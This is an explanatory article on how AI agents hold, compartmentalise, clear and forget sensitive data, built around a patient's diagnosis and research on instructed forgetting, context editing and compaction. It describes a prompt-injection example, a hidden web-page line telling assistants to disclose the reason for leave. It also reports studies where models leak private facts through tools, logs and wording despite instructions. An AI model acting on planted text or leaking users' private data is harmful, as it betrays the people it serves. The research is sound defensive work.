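# How AI agents can separate, clear and forget sensitive information

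## Where an AI agent holds information, and what forgetting would mean

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model decides what to do next and ordinary software does it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools may search a mailbox, fill in a web form or send a message. People now give agents tasks that involve private documents, and one agent often does many tasks for the same person. Information the agent needs for one task can then turn up in another and do harm.

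Suppose Ana has lymphoma and asks her assistant, an agent with access to her mailbox and documents, to file a claim with her health insurer, which needs the diagnosis. Later she asks it to write to her employer to arrange sick leave. The employer needs to know that she will be away, but not why. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to keep the diagnosis out of that letter, from telling the model to forget it to deleting it inside secure hardware. These methods act on different parts of the agent, so it matters where the agent holds the diagnosis.

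### How the agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent has no memory between uses. Each time, it takes in a text and produces a continuation. The text it can read when it produces its next output is its context window, or context. Apart from what the model retains from training, any information it uses about Ana must be in that text. A  separate program, the harness, assembles the context, runs the tools and stores the files.

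*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness combines the standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends all of it to the model. The model either answers the user or names a tool and its inputs. If it names a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text again. The loop ends when the model answers. When the user writes a new message, the harness sends the earlier messages and tool results along with it. Codex's requests are stateless, meaning that each one carries the full history, so the server does not have to store the conversation between requests.

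In Ana's case, the first call contains only her request and the harness's usual instructions. The model issues a request for the hospital's letter, the harness opens the file and appends its text, and from then on the diagnosis is in the context. If Ana then asks for the letter to her employer in the same conversation, the harness sends the whole history again, including the hospital's letter, and the model drafts the new letter with the word "lymphoma" in its context. Nobody decided that this step should have the diagnosis; it is there because the harness appends text without sorting it. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source personal agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw), and in all of them successive tools shared one context, with no deliberate policy for keeping their data apart.

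### Where the diagnosis can end up

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the harness uses compaction, which replaces earlier text with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. The summary can keep a line such as "filed claim for Ana's lymphoma treatment" after the hospital letter it came from is gone. Such a summary is a derived copy, as is any note, file or index entry that the agent makes from the original. Derived copies are hard to find because their wording can differ from the original's. For example, a search for "lymphoma" would miss a note that says "Ana is at the hospital every third Monday".

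Many agents also have a persistent memory, which holds information outside the context for use in later sessions. Session histories and tool outputs start out as temporary, but Pirch and colleagues note that memory updates can make them permanent. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Memorix* that stored information can return to the context in several ways. The harness inserts some files before the loop starts and loads others when the agent opens them, and some systems search the memory for passages similar to the task at hand. Such a search is a risk for Ana, because a note about her treatment might lie unused for weeks and then come back when she asks for a letter about sick leave, a closely related subject.

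Information also remains in the files the agent has written, such as the completed claim form, and in the messages it has sent. The insurer has the claim, and nothing done to the agent can recall it. Tool calls are messages too, though users seldom see them. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, includes a test of five models on 100 scenarios each. The agents passed unfiltered sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and their logs contained such data even more often. In over 65% of scenarios, sensitive data leaked through a tool or log but not in the answer to the user, so checking only the answer, such as the letter to Ana's employer, would miss the leak. Messages between agents are also hard to search because, as *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) points out, the model restates the task in its own words when it delegates, and a search for the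 exact term may find nothing.

The company that runs the model also keeps its own copies in logs, and it may cache the intermediate results of the model's computation to avoid processing the same text twice. OpenAI, for example, removes the inputs and outputs of its business interface from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

That leaves the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns input into output. Ordinary use does not change them, so Ana's diagnosis can get into the weights only if a developer later trains a model on her conversations. Training starts with pretraining on a very large body of text, followed by alignment training, which trains the model to be helpful, honest, safe and obedient to legitimate instructions.

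### Four operations under one name

People use the word "forgetting" for four operations, and each of them reaches a different part of this inventory.

| Operation | What happens | Ana's diagnosis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Disregarding (instructed forgetting) | Someone tells the model to ignore text that stays in its context | Present in every later call; only the model's obedience keeps it out of the letter |
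| Removal from the context (context clearing) | The harness leaves the text out of later calls | Absent from the next call, unless a summary, a memory or a file brings it back |
| Deletion of stored copies | The harness or the provider erases records | Gone from the records that the deletion reached; an open conversation may still contain it |
| Unlearning | A developer changes the weights of a trained model | Unchanged in context, files and logs; the operation matters only if the diagnosis was in the training data |

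A user who presses "delete" on a saved memory will probably assume that the assistant can no longer use it. Yet the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls a forget request that does not reach every derived store "only a retrieval edit". It also found that research on recoverability has dealt almost entirely with unlearning in model weights. Ana's diagnosis arrived last week in a file, so it would not be in the weights. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion in a way that fits her case better, as covering the matching content and all messages derived from it.

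Compartmentalisation limits who receives information, whereas forgetting deals with information that the agent has already received. A compartment is a separate context or store with rules on what may enter and leave. If the harness writes the employer's letter in a fresh context that contains Ana's request for leave and nothing about the claim, no information about the claim has to be removed from that context later. Two old rules from computer security apply here. Least privilege gives each component only the access that its job requires, and need-to-know applies the same restriction to information. For example, Pirch and colleagues write that a weather tool should not require access to private emails.

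The rules matter more for agents than for most software because of prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in data that an agent reads. A web page with the employer's leave policy might contain a hidden line instructing assistants to state the reason for the absence. The model might comply despite Ana's instructions, but it could reveal her diagnosis only if the diagnosis was in its context. Pirch and colleagues therefore treat the model as an untrusted component and want the surrounding software to enforce the limits.

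### The unexposed agent

How would anyone tell whether an agent has forgotten? The strictest answer compares it with an unexposed agent, an otherwise identical agent that never received the information. Forgetting is complete if, for any later input, the two agents' outputs have the same distribution. In symbols, for every later input *x* and every possible output *y*,

P(*y* | *x*, agent that forgot) = P(*y* | *x*, unexposed agent).

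Models choose their words partly at random, so one harmless letter proves little, and the comparison has to be between distributions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unexposed agent would ask for nine weeks of leave in 2 letters out of 100, and an agent that had read the hospital's letter would do so in 60 out of 100. A reader who knew these rates and saw a request for nine weeks should multiply the odds that the agent had read the hospital's letter by 30. If the two distributions are equal, that factor is 1 for every possible letter, so a reader can learn nothing about the exposure from any letter.

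In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) formalize this standard for a running agent. They write the agent's state after step *t* as a function of its previous state and whatever arrives at that step: *R*<sub>t</sub> = *F*(*R*<sub>t−1</sub>, *o*<sub>t</sub>). If a sensitive item arrives at step τ, an agent that receives it and one that doesn't are in identical states up to step τ − 1. From step τ on, anything the exposed agent computes may depend on the item, even where no trace of it is visible. To remove the item, they restore the state from just before it arrived and rerun the rest of the session without it. This takes *T* − τ + 1 steps in a session of *T* steps, and they prove that no exact method can take fewer in the worst case. If Ana's session has 20 steps and the hospital's letter arrives at step 12, the harness has to rerun nine steps.

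The proof assumes the agent has done nothing irreversible in the meantime, and filing an insurance claim is hard to reverse. It also does not cover the model's weights or other clues in the conversation that point to the same fact.

An experiment from the same work shows why the standard refers to behaviour rather than words. The agent had to choose between two nearly equivalent providers after the user had revoked a preference against one of them. An agent restarted without the preference avoided that provider in 32% of episodes. After an instruction to forget, or after deletion of the memory record, the agent avoided it in 100%. It never mentioned the preference, so a search of its output would have wrongly suggested that it had forgotten. These were small open models, much weaker than those in commercial assistants, so the percentages may not carry over, but an output search would miss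 an unstated influence in a model of any size.

Other researchers have begun to include an unexposed agent in their tests. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, deleted the original record and asked for the code. The agent produced it in about two thirds of cases. A matched agent that had never received the code produced it in none, which shows that the first agent's answers came from the earlier exposure and not from lucky guesses. The code had survived in a summary that the deletion did not touch. Because the researchers had built that summary by copying the records word for word, the result mainly demonstrates that this failure can happen and does not estimate how often commercial products fail.

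### Two letters to the employer

Suppose Ana's instruction was only "Ask my employer for sick leave from 2 November." Here is a letter that an assistant might write with the hospital's letter in its context:

> Dear Ms Keller, I am writing on behalf of Ana, who will need nine weeks of sick leave from 2 November. This is a very hard time for her and her family, and she is grateful for your understanding. On her return she would like to work from home at first, to avoid crowded rooms, and to keep every third Monday free.

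And here is one from an unexposed agent:

> Dear Ms Keller, Ana requests sick leave from 2 November. Her doctor's certificate will give the expected length. Please let Ana know if you need anything else.

Neither letter contains "lymphoma" or even "diagnosis", so a filter for those words would pass both. But the first letter specifies nine weeks, has a grave tone and mentions crowded rooms, and the unexposed agent had no reason to write it that way. An attentive manager could work out a good deal from these details.

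The length of a leave is a clue to the illness, though a weak one on its own. *Occupational musculoskeletal and mental disorders as the most frequent associations*, a ten-year cohort study of sick leave, reports a median absence of 60 days for cancers, 35 for mental disorders and 8 for respiratory diseases, but absences for cancer ranged from 1 to 586 days. In *Evaluating sickness absence duration by musculoskeletal and mental health issues*, absences for mental illness among Scottish healthcare workers averaged 53 days, so nine weeks would fit depression there about as well as lymphoma. Nine weeks does make a cold very unlikely, and together with the crowded rooms and the third Mondays, it leaves the manager with a short list of possible illnesses.

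Current models write such letters even when their instructions warn against it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five recent models answer routine messages, such as hotel bookings and dinner arrangements, for invented users whose stored records pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble. A second model read only the reply and guessed the sensitive fact. As in the unexposed-agent comparison, the researchers also ran the same assistant without the sensitive records and subtracted the guesser's success rate in that control. When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1-Sol never used any of the words on the researchers' list for the sensitive fact, but the guesser still got it right at the first attempt in 21.0% of cases and within three attempts in 25.2%. First-guess rates for the other four models ranged from 13.0% to 33.4%, and a higher reasoning effort did not help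 GPT-6.1-Sol. The researchers counted a case as a leak if any one of five drafts gave the fact away, so the risk from a single letter is lower. Many of the clues came from help that the task did not require, such as a request for a refrigerator for medicine, which resembles the assistant's remark about crowded rooms.

Leaks can also occur where the secret has no practical bearing on the text. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but a second model shown two of them could match the word to the right one in up to 79% of trials, against 50% by chance. When told to avoid everything associated with the word, most models steered so far away from it that the second model picked the wrong story more often than chance, and someone who knew this could reverse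 the guess. Short jokes did not reveal the word, because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the secret was. A leave request that follows a fixed form may likewise be safer than a warm personal letter, because it leaves the model fewer choices that the diagnosis could influence.

The unexposed agent is a demanding standard, but the employer may still guess correctly even when an assistant meets it. If Ana herself tells the assistant to ask for nine weeks, the unexposed agent will too, and the manager may draw the same conclusion from its letter. The standard rules out only what the hospital's letter added. Somebody still has to decide which facts the letter-writing step should have. The dates of Ana's absence are a harder case than the name of her illness, because the employer needs the dates but they are also a clue.

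## Telling a model to forget: the overwritten-values test and ICF-Bench

The simplest way to keep the diagnosis out of Ana's letter to her employer is to ask the model to forget it. Once the claim has gone to the insurer, Ana types, "Forget my diagnosis. Now ask my employer for sick leave from 2 November." The model's next input still includes the hospital's letter and the claim, along with her new request. The request may well work, because developers train models to follow instructions, but experiments are needed to show how often it does.

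### Why the instruction removes nothing

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It brings information from earlier tokens into the current step through a mechanism called attention. In the standard design, the model gives every token in the context a score for its relevance to the current step, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scores are *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>, the weight of token *i* is

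*w*<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>*s*<sub>n</sub></sup>).

The model then adds up the tokens' contents in proportion to these weights. It repeats this in each successive layer, where several units called attention heads do it in parallel.

Suppose a single attention head has only two items in its context, Ana's request for leave with score *r* and her diagnosis with score *d*. The weight of the diagnosis is 1 / (1 + e<sup>*r*−*d*</sup>), which is 0.5 if the scores are equal. An instruction to forget could lead the model to score the diagnosis lower. Its weight falls to 0.01 when e<sup>*r*−*d*</sup> is 99, which requires a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6, between the scores. A gap of 6.9 would bring the weight down to 0.001. No finite gap makes it zero, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. If the harness deletes the diagnosis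 from the context, its term drops out of the sum.

The diagnosis is harder to suppress when it is repeated, as it may be in the hospital's letter, the claim and the agent's report of filing the claim. If 99 tokens carry the diagnosis, and each scores 4.6 below the single request, their combined weight is back at 0.5.

The instruction also comes too late to change how the model processed the hospital's letter, because in most language models a token's internal representation depends only on the tokens before it. The claim's tokens came after the letter and have absorbed information from it, so an attention head that put almost no weight on the letter could still pick up the diagnosis from the claim. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of prompts that contain several tasks in a row, starts from the same observation. Because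 the tasks share one attention mechanism, information from earlier tasks can influence the model's predictions for later ones.

An instruction to forget may still work. A weight of 0.01 may not change a single word of the letter, and later layers may reduce or cancel the effect of what an earlier one passed on. But nothing in the mechanism ensures this, so success depends on what the model learned in training.

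### The overwritten-values test

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested whether models can ignore information that later text has replaced, which is easier than keeping a secret. They gave each model a long list that repeatedly updated the values of categories such as "visual art" or "landform". Visual art might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat and finally seascape, with updates to other categories mixed in at random. They then asked for the latest value of every category. The main experiment used 46 categories with between 3 and 400 updates each, so in the longest lists each category had 399 outdated values and one correct one. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, and the tests ended in May 2025.

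The question names each category and the right answer is always its last value, so the model has little to search for. Yet accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. A model that dropped steadily in this way from 100% at 3 updates to zero at 400 would lose about 14 points with every doubling. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same category. With few updates, the models tended to pick a value just before the latest one. With more updates, the errors came from further back, and with the most updates, many answers were among the first values in the list or did not occur in it.

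Larger models stayed accurate through more updates. At 400 updates, all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero, while the largest models remained relatively accurate. Context window length made no significant difference, so a model that accepts longer documents is not necessarily better at ignoring outdated parts of them.

However, the finding about size is uncertain. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test, also with 46 categories, on 39 models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. Size explained only 6% of the differences between models in recalling the latest value, compared with 26% in Wang and Sun's data, and the link was no longer statistically significant. They suggest this is because their sample contained more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total parameter count overstates their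 capacity. Average accuracy fell from 94% at 3 values per category to 3% at 300, but models varied widely. On a combined score with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 170, while o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, reached only 22.

Input length alone cannot explain the errors. Wang and Sun kept the list the same length, with all 46 categories in it, and varied only how many of them the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was almost always right when it had to report two categories and right less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. The number of outdated values per category also stayed the same, so part of the difficulty seems to come from answering many questions at once. A letter to an employer needs only a few facts, so writing one is near the easy end of this experiment.

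In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by repeatedly overwriting a single value and filling the rest of the text with unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, was nearly perfect on texts of the same length without overwriting, but its accuracy fell as the number of old values rose. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. With 256 old values, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, returned an outdated one in 32 of 36 trials, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly, so newer models appear able to pass the simple form of the test, in which only one value changes.

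They still fail on harder versions. Guo and colleagues also wrote logs of 2,048 operations, such as moving parcels between storage slots, and asked what a given slot now contained. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 questions right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18, though nine of Opus's answers ran out of space. Both answered all 40 when they saw the final state directly. These logs are a weaker test of forgetting than the lists, because they require a long chain of dependent calculations, in which a model can make mistakes even when old information doesn't interfere.

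### What goes wrong inside the model

A model that returns an old value may have lost the current one, or it may have both and select the wrong one. To find out which, Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a value from the model's internal state. When Qwen gave an outdated answer, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that there was nothing real to learn, such probabilities stayed between 3.2% and 6.4%. Qwen therefore still had the current value in its internal state but selected the outdated one.

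The attention weights also support this. As Qwen answered, its attention heads divided their weight between old and current values, and the old values' share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the answer was wrong, after adjusting for length. Shifting attention towards the current value corrected most of the errors in which Qwen gave an old value. This fix requires access to the model's internals, which Ana does not have, and someone must first mark the value the model should use.

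The probe result also suggests how a secret could influence a letter that never mentions it, since a value can remain readable inside the model even when the model answers with a different one. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) reports that even in models trained to forget on request, the correct answer persists up to the last layer.

### Instructions, reminders and a staged ending

Wang and Sun then tried to help the models by inserting instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the list, after most of the outdated values. At 100 updates per category, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse with the instruction than without it. The models' wrong answers now tended to be values from just before the instruction. Categories in the same list that had no such instruction did not show this cluster, so the instruction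 itself seems to have shifted the models' answers towards its position in the list.

That is a practical worry for Ana, because "forget that I have lymphoma" mentions lymphoma again right before the request for the letter. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of such a reminder by changing only the position of a sentence that said an earlier preference was no longer current. When the sentence was closer to the question, Qwen returned the old preference 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o made no such errors in either position, so stronger models may be immune. Still, "disregard the hospital's letter" is probably safer than wording that names the illness.

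Wang and Sun tried four other insertions:

- A request to pay close attention to the updates that follow had little effect.
- A request to work out which part of the list mattered before answering helped no model and harmed GPT-4.1-mini. The models correctly stated that the answers were at the end, then failed to return them.
- A sentence announcing that the session had ended and a new one was beginning also did little.
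- A simulated reset of the conversation worked much better. The researchers inserted an invented exchange in which the user asks for the current values and the assistant supplies made-up answers. A new user message then announces a fresh task and continues with the remaining updates.

With the simulated reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had at 30 to 45 without help. Wang and Sun think the model treats everything before the invented exchange as a finished task. Simply announcing a new session conveyed the same idea but helped little, so the format of a completed exchange seems to matter more than a statement that the task is over.

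Even with the reset, accuracy kept falling as the updates accumulated. The reset also weakens the influence of everything before it, including useful information. If Ana had mentioned her manager's name while working on the claim, the model might neglect that too. Most importantly, the hospital's letter stays in the context until the harness clears it, so a prompt injection could still extract it.

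Reasoning before answering did not help in Wang and Sun's experiments. In three of four pairs of models, the version that reasoned at length did no better than the ordinary one, and in their 2026 workshop version the decline persisted even with an unlimited reasoning budget. But these models date from early 2025, and GPT-5's perfect score on the single-value test suggests that the conclusion is out of date. Wang and Sun tested the forget instruction on the same generation of models.

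### People told to forget

The overwritten-values test comes from psychology, where experimenters have long taught people one association and then replaced it with another. Psychologists call it proactive interference when the old association disrupts recall of the new one. According to the studies that Wang and Sun cite, people resist it in two ways. They discard outdated associations as they learn new ones, so their accuracy eventually stops falling. They also benefit from being told to forget, which reduced the interference in a 2014 experiment by Festini and Reuter-Lorenz. The models that Wang and Sun tested showed no levelling off in accuracy and gained little from being told to forget.

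Chattaraj and Raj also found that all 39 models had more trouble recalling the latest value than the first one. People in comparable experiments usually have more trouble recalling the older material, because the new material disturbs it. The models' scores on the two tasks were only weakly correlated (0.21), and o1, one of the worst at recalling the latest value, was the best at recalling the first. A hospital's letter that arrives early in a conversation may therefore be harder to displace than Ana would expect from human memory.

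The comparison makes people look somewhat better than they are. Nobody in a psychology laboratory has to keep track of 18,400 updates, the number in Wang and Sun's longest lists. An experiment on interference shows that the old item disturbs recall of the new one less, but the person may still know the old item. A human assistant told to forget Ana's diagnosis would also remember it, and Ana would be relying on his discretion.

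### ICF-Bench: forgetting in conversation

Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting in conversation, which is much closer to how people use assistants than lists of art words are. Their paper, *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, presents ICF-Bench, a set of 2,000 multi-turn dialogues. ICF stands for in-context forgetting, which they define as selectively forgetting interfering information in the context while retaining what is useful, without changing the model's weights. The definition includes retaining useful information because a model that ignored the entire conversation would forget everything it should but be useless. One part of the benchmark, Dynamic Preference, covers preferences that change during a dialogue.

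The models did well when a dialogue contained nothing to forget and struggled when it did. Models that remembered better in the first case were not reliably better at forgetting in the second. Developers often advertise how well a model recalls details from long documents, but a buyer cannot infer from such a score that the model will avoid using a detail it was told to forget. Longer contexts had different effects in different scenarios, so shortening a conversation won't always help.

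A benchmark's question format can also hide the failure. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on Dynamic Preference with multiple-choice questions and with free answers. Accuracy was nearly the same, but the model gave an old preference in 82.1% of its wrong free answers, compared with 29.4% of its wrong multiple-choice answers. Agents write letters and messages in their own words, so the free-answer figure is the relevant one for them.

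### Outdated information and withheld information

Suppose Ana first asks for leave from 2 November and then changes the date to the 9th. If the letter still gives the 2nd, the assistant has used outdated information by mistake. If the letter gives the 9th but mentions her need to avoid crowded rooms, the assistant has included information that is correct and current but that her employer should not have. People would call both errors a failure to forget, and the word "interference" in ICF-Bench's definition can cover both, but they need different tests.

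For the date, the model only has to choose the new value over the old one. It can still attend to the old date a good deal without harm, as long as the letter contains the right one. The diagnosis has no replacement, and even a weak influence from it can show in the letter's tone. Ana's employer might also try to find out why she was absent, but nobody has a motive to extract the old date. So a model could score perfectly on the overwritten-values test and still write a letter that reveals the diagnosis.

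*Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) treats the two abilities as separate tasks, each with its own measure. In one, the model has to keep a secret in later turns, and in the other it has to answer according to constraints that have changed since the start.

The clearest evidence that a system can give a new value without forgetting the old one comes from *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers wrote 50 long invented conversations with 135 requests to forget something, such as a home address or all medical details. Some of the requests replaced a fact with a new one. On the two stronger of the three underlying models, every system tested gave the new value in at least 61.9% of these cases. But the old value resurfaced when the researchers asked for it indirectly, through role play or with a yes-or-no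 guess.

Most of the systems tested on ICF-Bench kept information in a separate memory, but two recent models were given the full conversation, so a request to forget was just an instruction, like Ana's. Each conversation also had a second version with small talk in place of the request, to check that the model would otherwise have known the fact. This differs from a comparison with an unexposed agent because the model received the information in both versions. GPT-5.6-Luna recalled 84.4% of the facts when it wasn't asked to forget them. When it was asked, it gave the desired response, either reporting a fact as unavailable or giving the new value, in only 26.8% of cases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 53.6%.

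DeepSeek scored better, but it also lost access, in effect, to the kind of facts Ana would want it to keep. It answered only 46.0% of the questions about unrelated matters correctly, and in 66 of its 81 failures it replied that it did not have the information. An assistant that behaved like this might withhold the date of the leave along with the diagnosis.

Requests to forget were also weak against trick questions. They stopped a trick that would otherwise have worked in 27.6% of trials with GPT-5.6-Luna and 32.9% with DeepSeek. The remaining trials include tricks that would have failed anyway, so their share is not a leakage rate. The strictest measure required correct responses to every question about a request and to the questions about unrelated facts. GPT-5.6-Luna passed it on none of the 135 requests and DeepSeek on one.

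Models can also disclose information that is up to date and that nobody has asked them to forget. *CIMemories*, a benchmark of invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each, sets tasks for which some attributes are necessary and others are inappropriate to share. The models it covers disclosed up to 69% of the attributes they should have withheld, and those that disclosed less often did the tasks less well. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different attributes on different runs. Asking the models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem. If Ana has the assistant redraft her letter until she likes the tone, each new draft is another chance for the assistant to reveal the diagnosis.

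## Clearing and summarising the context: Claude Code and Codex

The hospital's letter stays in the conversation even after the assistant is told to forget it, but the harness assembles the text that the model receives and can leave the letter out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and OpenAI's Codex have commands that shorten or clear the context, and both companies offer similar tools to developers of other agents. Ana's assistant could start a new session, delete the results of old tool calls or replace the conversation with a summary.

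### Starting a new session

Both programs have a /clear command. In Codex, it clears the terminal and starts a fresh chat, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. Anthropic recommends using it in Claude Code when switching to unrelated work, because an old conversation takes up space that the next task needs and uses tokens with every message. Anthropic doesn't list privacy as a reason, but clearing would also help Ana, because the next call to the model would contain neither the hospital's letter nor anything the assistant had written about it in that conversation.

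Clearing the context removes every passage, so nobody has to judge which ones are sensitive. It also removes the useful ones, so Ana would have to give her manager's name again.

Even in a new session, Claude Code loads a file of standing instructions, the notes in its automatic memory and the names of the available tools before the user types anything. If one of those notes mentions Ana's treatment, that information is in the context from the start. The assistant can also still open the hospital's letter among her documents, and a request for sick leave gives it some reason to look there. The new session would match the unexposed agent only if its notes contained no trace of the illness and it had no access to the letter.

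### Deleting old tool results

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a more selective tool for developers. Once the input exceeds a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens, Anthropic's servers remove the oldest tool results before the text reaches the model. They keep the three most recent tool calls with their results and replace each deleted result with a placeholder that shows the model it was removed. The developer can change both numbers and exempt particular tools from clearing.

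This rule depends on length and age, so it may never delete the hospital's letter. Filing one claim and writing one letter could easily take fewer than 100,000 tokens, in which case the servers would delete nothing.

If the session grows long enough to trigger clearing, the hospital's letter disappears, but the inputs of the tool calls stay by default, including the insurance claim with the diagnosis filled in. The developer can delete the inputs too, but the assistant's messages to Ana remain. On recent Claude models, so does the model's reasoning from all earlier turns, unless the developer clears it separately. If the agent has a memory tool, the model also receives a warning shortly before the clearing so that it can save important information to files. It may then save the diagnosis to persistent memory.

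A developer can also delete the letter with custom code, since the harness holds the full history. On Anthropic's newest models, such an edit can invalidate the model's stored reasoning in every later turn. For accounts opened since 31 August 2026, the servers reject a request that contains invalidated reasoning unless the developer has opted to drop it. Dropping it helps Ana, because that reasoning may depend on the letter. Yao and colleagues' exact method would replace the later messages too.

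Anthropic introduced context editing in 2025 mainly to make agents work better. In its internal test of search agents, context editing improved performance by 29% alone and by 39% with the memory tool. In a test with 100 turns of web search, it cut token use by 84%. Improving performance and reducing token use don't require the tool to clear sensitive old results in preference to harmless ones.

### Compaction

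Compaction relies on the model's judgement of what to keep. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction* describes for developers, the model writes a summary of the conversation when the input passes a threshold, and the server stores it in a special block. On later requests, the server drops everything before that block, so the model continues from the summary. Users of Claude Code and Codex can also start compaction themselves with /compact. In Claude Code, they can add a topic for the summary to focus on, or summarise only part of the conversation.

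Claude Code then reloads most of what it loaded at the start of the session and reopens up to five of the files it has read or edited, choosing those that changed most recently. For a file over 5,000 tokens, it inserts only the location. If the completed claim form is a short file that Ana's assistant has just edited, the full form may return to the context even if the summary left out some of its contents.

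| Operation | What leaves the context | What remains or returns | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The whole conversation | Standing instructions and saved notes | The user |
| Deletion of tool results | The oldest results | Messages, recent results and, by default, the inputs of tool calls | The developer, through a rule based on length and age |
| Compaction | The original text of the conversation | A summary and, in Claude Code, up to five files | The user or a length threshold decides when; the model decides what the summary contains |

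### Why a summary tends to keep the diagnosis

Developers built compaction to let an agent continue a long task, so they tell the model to keep whatever might help. The default prompt in Anthropic's software kit lists the state of the task, the next steps, the user's preferences, any promises made to the user and details of the subject "that aren't obvious". It also includes an instruction to keep information when in doubt if that would prevent repeated work. In AWS's *Compaction*, which documents the same feature on Amazon's cloud service, the instruction is to "write down anything that would be helpful". A good summary will therefore keep Ana's diagnosis, which explains the claim and which the assistant will need if the insurer writes back. The model will drop the diagnosis only if it judges it useless for the rest of the task.

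How often a particular detail survives depends heavily on the prompt. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tracked an attacker's account number through summaries of banking tasks, which the small model GPT-4o-mini wrote. Across the eight compaction prompts that come with Claude Code, the share of summaries that kept the number ranged from 10% to 85%. Under Claude Code's default prompt, lengthening the session with up to 64 harmless tool calls before or after the item containing the number left its survival rate about the same or higher. In live sessions with Claude Opus 5.5, the summary kept the number in 19 of 20 cases.

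A developer can replace the default prompt with one that tells the model to omit health information. This still relies on the model following an instruction, but the model has to comply only once, whereas it would have to keep complying with an instruction to disregard text in its context. The harness or a person can also read the summary before the model uses it. Fei and colleagues tried a prompt written to suppress identifiers such as account numbers, and none of the summaries kept the attacker's account number. They did not test whether a model would also leave out "Ana is at the hospital every third Monday", which is harder than omitting an exact string such as an account number.

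Developers cannot inspect some summaries. OpenAI offers a form of compaction that runs on its servers and returns an encrypted item, which carries earlier state and reasoning into later calls. OpenAI describes the item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. A harness therefore cannot check it for the word "lymphoma" or a paraphrase.

### What a summary has to lose

A summary is much shorter than the conversation, so it has to lose some information. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) worked out how much in *Context Compaction Theory*. They model compaction as a message from a sender, who has seen the whole conversation, to a receiver, who sees only the message and then gets a question. Computer scientists have long studied this arrangement. Its one-way communication complexity is the smallest number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to answer within a given error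 rate.

Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient summary has exactly this length. Any summariser and the model that reads its summary are also a sender and a receiver, with the same message and the same errors, and the converse holds too. The two minimum lengths must therefore be equal, and known results about communication apply directly to compaction.

They also compare free-form summaries, which may use any wording, with compaction that only selects pieces of the original. Suppose a conversation may mention any of *n* items, each of which takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to write down, and someone later asks which ones it mentioned. A free-form summary can use one bit per possible item to record whether it was mentioned, which takes *n* bits. A method that only selects pieces must be able to keep every item in the worst case, which takes *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. With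 1,024 items, the free-form summary needs 1,024 bits and the selection method needs 10,240.

Both results concern how much a summary can hold in total, but a single secret takes up very little of that space. Identifying one illness from a list of 1,024 takes 10 bits, less than two characters of ordinary text, so any realistic limit on a summary's length would still leave room for Ana's diagnosis.

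An experiment in the same work shows that summarising can lose specific details. The researchers put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise them. They told the model in advance that it would only have to say whether a given address had been on the list. The summaries came to about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address. In three runs, the model then gave the wrong answer 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time, no better than chance. With the full list in its context, it was wrong only 2% of the time. A Bloom filter, a data structure designed for such questions, would be wrong about a third of the time at the same size.

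So compaction can remove details, such as individual addresses, almost completely. But the summaries still described the list in general terms, as a mixture of well-known sites, fraudulent copies of bank and payment pages, and many pages about Montreal and hockey. For Ana, the general description is the more sensitive part. A summary of her session might lose the dosage and the name of the ward but keep the fact that she is having cancer treatment.

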